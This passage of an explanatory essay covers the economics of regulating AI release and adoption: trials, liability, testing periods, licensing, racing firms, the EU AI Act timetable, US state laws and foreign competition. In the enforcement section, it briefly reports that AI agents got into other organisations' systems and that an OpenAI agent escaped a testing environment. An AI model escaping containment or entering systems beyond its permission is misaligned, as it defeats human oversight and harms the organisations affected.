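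If the government cannot withdraw AI, it should allow only partial use, because wider use provides more evidence but also increases the damage that the government cannot undo. Waiting is more attractive if the government can get the evidence from a laboratory, because nobody has to be exposed to the harm.

AI risks fall in different parts of this table. Testers can check whether a model can break into a computer network before it is released, but they can hardly simulate how years of chatbot use would affect a generation of schoolchildren. A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers but cannot recall one whose weights it has published. A government could therefore reasonably allow a new tutoring chatbot while delaying the publication of a model's weights.

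Gans also considers preparations that would limit the damage, such as better cybersecurity or support for people who lose their jobs. If harm appears only once AI is in use but can be reversed, these preparations make the information from early adoption less valuable, because there is less damage to avoid.

### Permission to test and permission to release

A government may be able to learn about harm from a trial with a few thousand people, without waiting for widespread use. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose two separate decisions in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. The regulator first either allows full release or limits the developer to a trial of a certain size. After seeing the results, it either approves a wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the product.

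The size of the trial matters because the trial exposes participants and other people to harm. In the model, early participants provide the most information. For instance, if 10,000 people are enough to guarantee a result, a trial of 100 might have a 10% chance of producing one and a trial of 2,500 a 50% chance.

They prefer this approach to taxes or liability because developers and regulators may honestly disagree about risk. Suppose a product is worth 20 to its users and would cause damage of 100 if it went wrong. The regulator puts the chance of that at 30%, and the developer puts it at 10%. Even if the developer had to pay for all the damage, it would expect to pay only 10, so it would release the product. The regulator would expect damage of 30, which is more than the product is worth.

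A tax charged before release could reflect the regulator's estimate, but it would not produce a trial of the right size. An optimistic developer expects the trial to go well, so it wants to include too many people. To set a tax that corrects for this, the regulator would need to know what the developer believes, but the developer could lower its tax by pretending to be more worried. A limit on the number of participants works whatever the developer believes.

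In this argument, the outcome is judged by the regulator's beliefs. If the developer is right about the risk, the approval process needlessly delays a useful product. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators and the two broadly agree about risk.

Their model gives little guidance on irreversible releases. It treats each one as a single decision in which the regulator compares the expected benefits and harms. In practice, a developer could run a reversible trial on its own servers before publishing an AI model's weights, as long as the trial could reveal what people might do with the downloaded version.

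### How rivals change the advice

None of these three models includes firms competing to release first. When firms race, waiting for evidence from the market is dangerous because several may release unsafe products before anyone learns they are unsafe. In the example where the first firm to release kept 80% of the market, a testing period that bound both firms would have raised each firm's earnings from 17.5 to 22.5, so regulation could have helped the firms as well as the public.

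The advice changes when firms wait to learn from each other. Suppose two firms have products that share the same risks, with a 55% chance that both are unsafe. A private test catches 70% of unsafe products, and the first firm to release keeps 55% of the market. In the model by Choi and colleagues, only one firm releases early. It earns about 15, while the other waits to see what happens and earns about 20. If a regulator banned early release, both would have to rely on their own tests, and their combined earnings would fall from 35 to 17.

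The ban would still cut the chance of an accident from 55% to about 28%, because at least one firm's private test would often find the fault, and if both tests found it, neither firm would release. If an accident would mostly harm outsiders, the ban could be worth the lost profit. A small supervised trial with published results might be better than either choice, since both firms could learn from it while few people were exposed.

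If firms already release too slowly, a longer compulsory delay adds to the loss. A regulator could instead pay for the first trial or require the developer to share its results. If firms are racing because each expects the others to, a rule might need to last only long enough to convince each firm that the others will wait.

### Four ways to regulate

Liability makes firms pay for harm after it happens, which raises the cost of rushing, *L*. It requires little knowledge in advance, but courts must be able to trace the harm to a particular developer. It also works badly for catastrophes. A company with $100 billion that causes $500 billion in damage can pay at most a fifth of it, so the remaining $400 billion does not affect the company's decisions.

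Making a firm pay for all the harm can also be too strict, because its customers receive some of the benefit. Choi and colleagues find that a firm's incentives match society's when its share of the harm equals its share of the benefit. If a product earns its maker a profit of 100 and gives its customers a benefit worth 50, the maker should pay for two-thirds of the harm. But this aligns only the firms' joint interest with society's. Each firm could still release early to take customers from the other, so liability alone may not end a race.

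A common testing period addresses that problem more directly. If every developer has to give evaluators a finished model four weeks before release, none gains a head start by skipping the test. The evaluators need enough staff to avoid a queue, and they must be able to confirm that the released model is the one they tested.

Licensing requires the most capacity because officials have to decide whether each model is safe enough and defend their refusals. It suits dangers that are severe, irreversible and detectable in advance. An agency with too few examiners could delay safe models and still miss faults in dangerous ones, and the FDA's history suggests that a deadline for reviews would not solve this.

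Rules can also take effect only when a model reaches a certain capability. A government could require stronger safeguards once a model can break into a well-defended network, without having to predict when that will happen. This partly avoids Collingridge's problem, since the government can decide on a response early but impose it only when it is needed. The tests for the capability must be trustworthy, because a developer could avoid looking for one that would trigger expensive duties.

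Training compute is easier to measure than capability, and the EU uses it as one indicator of which models carry the greatest risks. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated as methods improve. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves each year, a model trained two years from now could match one that is at the threshold today while using a quarter of the compute.

All four approaches need staff who take time to hire and train. A government can wait for more evidence before it restricts a product, but if it also waits to build its capacity, it may be unable to act in time once the evidence arrives.

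### The European timetable

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers both release and adoption. It places one set of duties on developers of general-purpose models and applies another to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help select job applicants or assess borrowers. The second set was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus took effect six days before that date and postponed it, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains.

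| Date | What begins or falls due |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models |
| December 2, 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material; developers' duty to mark AI-generated content |
| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for member states to set up regulatory sandboxes |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
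| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems built into products |

The EU amendment both postponed some rules and added bans. The law firm VdA lists the new dates for high-risk systems, sandboxes and marking, and AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, describes the bans.

The EU delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems because it was not ready to apply them. According to the law firm Cobalt, the technical standards, the system for checking that products comply and the Commission's guidelines were all unfinished. A company told to make its hiring software "accurate" needs to know how accurate it must be and who will check.

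Governments were struggling to prepare too. A regulatory sandbox lets companies develop and test AI under official supervision before release, much like the trial stage that Guerreiro and colleagues propose. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, found that member states had considerable difficulty building the capacity to run these sandboxes. The EU later postponed the opening deadline to August 2027, only four months before the first high-risk duties apply.

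The delay may produce better rules, but companies can keep adopting high-risk systems in the meantime. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a cautious government keeps AI out of the most dangerous sectors while it learns. The EU has instead postponed many of the safeguards for those sectors. University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* says the delay may be a sensible response to bottlenecks but warns that it could leave people less protected.

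The start date can also encourage firms to hurry. The original Act exempted most high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties began, until their makers significantly changed the design. If the same exemption applies to the new dates, a company has a reason to release its product before December 2027, even without a close rival.

The EU has moved faster with general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

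The Commission's AI Office began using its powers quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had got into other organisations' systems during the summer. The companies had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

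One of the incidents began when an OpenAI agent escaped from a testing environment, before any ordinary customer was involved. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases. If the Act does not apply until a model is released, the office will have little power over companies' internal use of models, which could matter most in a race to speed up research. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on December 6 that formal investigations could open that month.

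Four months of enforcement are too few to show whether the office has enough technical specialists to judge the answers it receives. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus also gave the office a larger enforcement role, so it will need more specialists.

### Voluntary promises and state laws

The United States relies more on companies' promises, such as the White House accord, and on laws that apply after harm occurs. Guerreiro and colleagues think this approach makes most sense if developers understand the risks much better than officials do. Developers may well know more about a model's technical faults, but they can still be too optimistic, and they have a financial reason to be.

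California enacted a law in September 2025 that requires large frontier AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law that December. Such laws take less government capacity to enforce than licensing because officials do not approve each model, but someone still has to check whether the published frameworks are adequate and whether companies follow them.

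Colorado chose to regulate adoption as well as development. Its law requires developers and users of high-risk AI, such as hiring and lending systems, to assess and reduce the risk of discrimination. xAI sued to block the law in April 2026, before it was due to take effect, and the US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, according to Tech Counsel Tracker's *AI International Competition*.

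A legal challenge can weaken a law before a court decides the case. A company that would pay $5 million to comply and $8 million for breaking the law will comply if it is sure the law will survive. If it thinks the law has only a 50% chance of surviving, the expected penalty falls to $4 million and waiting looks cheaper.

### Foreign rivals

The main political objection to stricter rules in the United States is that they would help China. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that America should outpace China in innovation instead of burdening developers with "European style regulations". Industry groups used the same argument to support a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, a proposal Congress rejected. Arbel and Tokson reply that the United States weighs the costs and benefits of rules for drugs, cars and chemicals even though those industries also have foreign competitors.

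How much a rule shortens a country's lead depends on what the rule delays. Suppose American developers are 93 days ahead of their closest Chinese rival and have to test every model for four weeks before release. Their lead in released products falls to 65 days but does not keep shrinking, because they can continue their research during testing, so each new model is also only four weeks late. A limit on research or internal use would shorten the lead more, since each delay could slow work on the next model.

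A country's rules can apply to foreign companies. The EU's AI Act covers any developer that sells its models in the EU, so European and American firms face the same duties there. Firms that follow these rules could still lose customers in countries with looser ones, and a government has little control over people who download an open-weight model from abroad. The threat from foreign competition seems weaker for companies that only use AI, since European firms barely changed their plans when they learned about foreign adoption.

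Separate national rules can also become burdensome when they overlap. ProMarket suggests that different regimes can coexist when compliance costs little, but that governments will face pressure to harmonise as the differences grow. If five countries each required their own four-week test, one after another, the tests would delay a model by 20 weeks, compared with four weeks if all five accepted the same test.

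Developers may even prefer a rule that binds their main rivals. In Gan's model, the common pace that maximises the developers' joint payoff is much slower than the racing pace, so they would gain by slowing together, although each would gain more from an exemption. Leaving out a strong foreign competitor would reduce the benefit of slowing together, which is one reason Choi and colleagues call for cooperation between the United States and China.

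A rule that suits the companies it binds may not serve the public. The payoff in Gan's model leaves out the benefits to customers and the losses of people outside the industry. Large developers might also welcome a test that costs, say, $10 million, because it would be a minor expense for a company that spends billions on computing but could keep a start-up out of the market. A government could reduce this problem by paying for the test or requiring it only for the most capable models.
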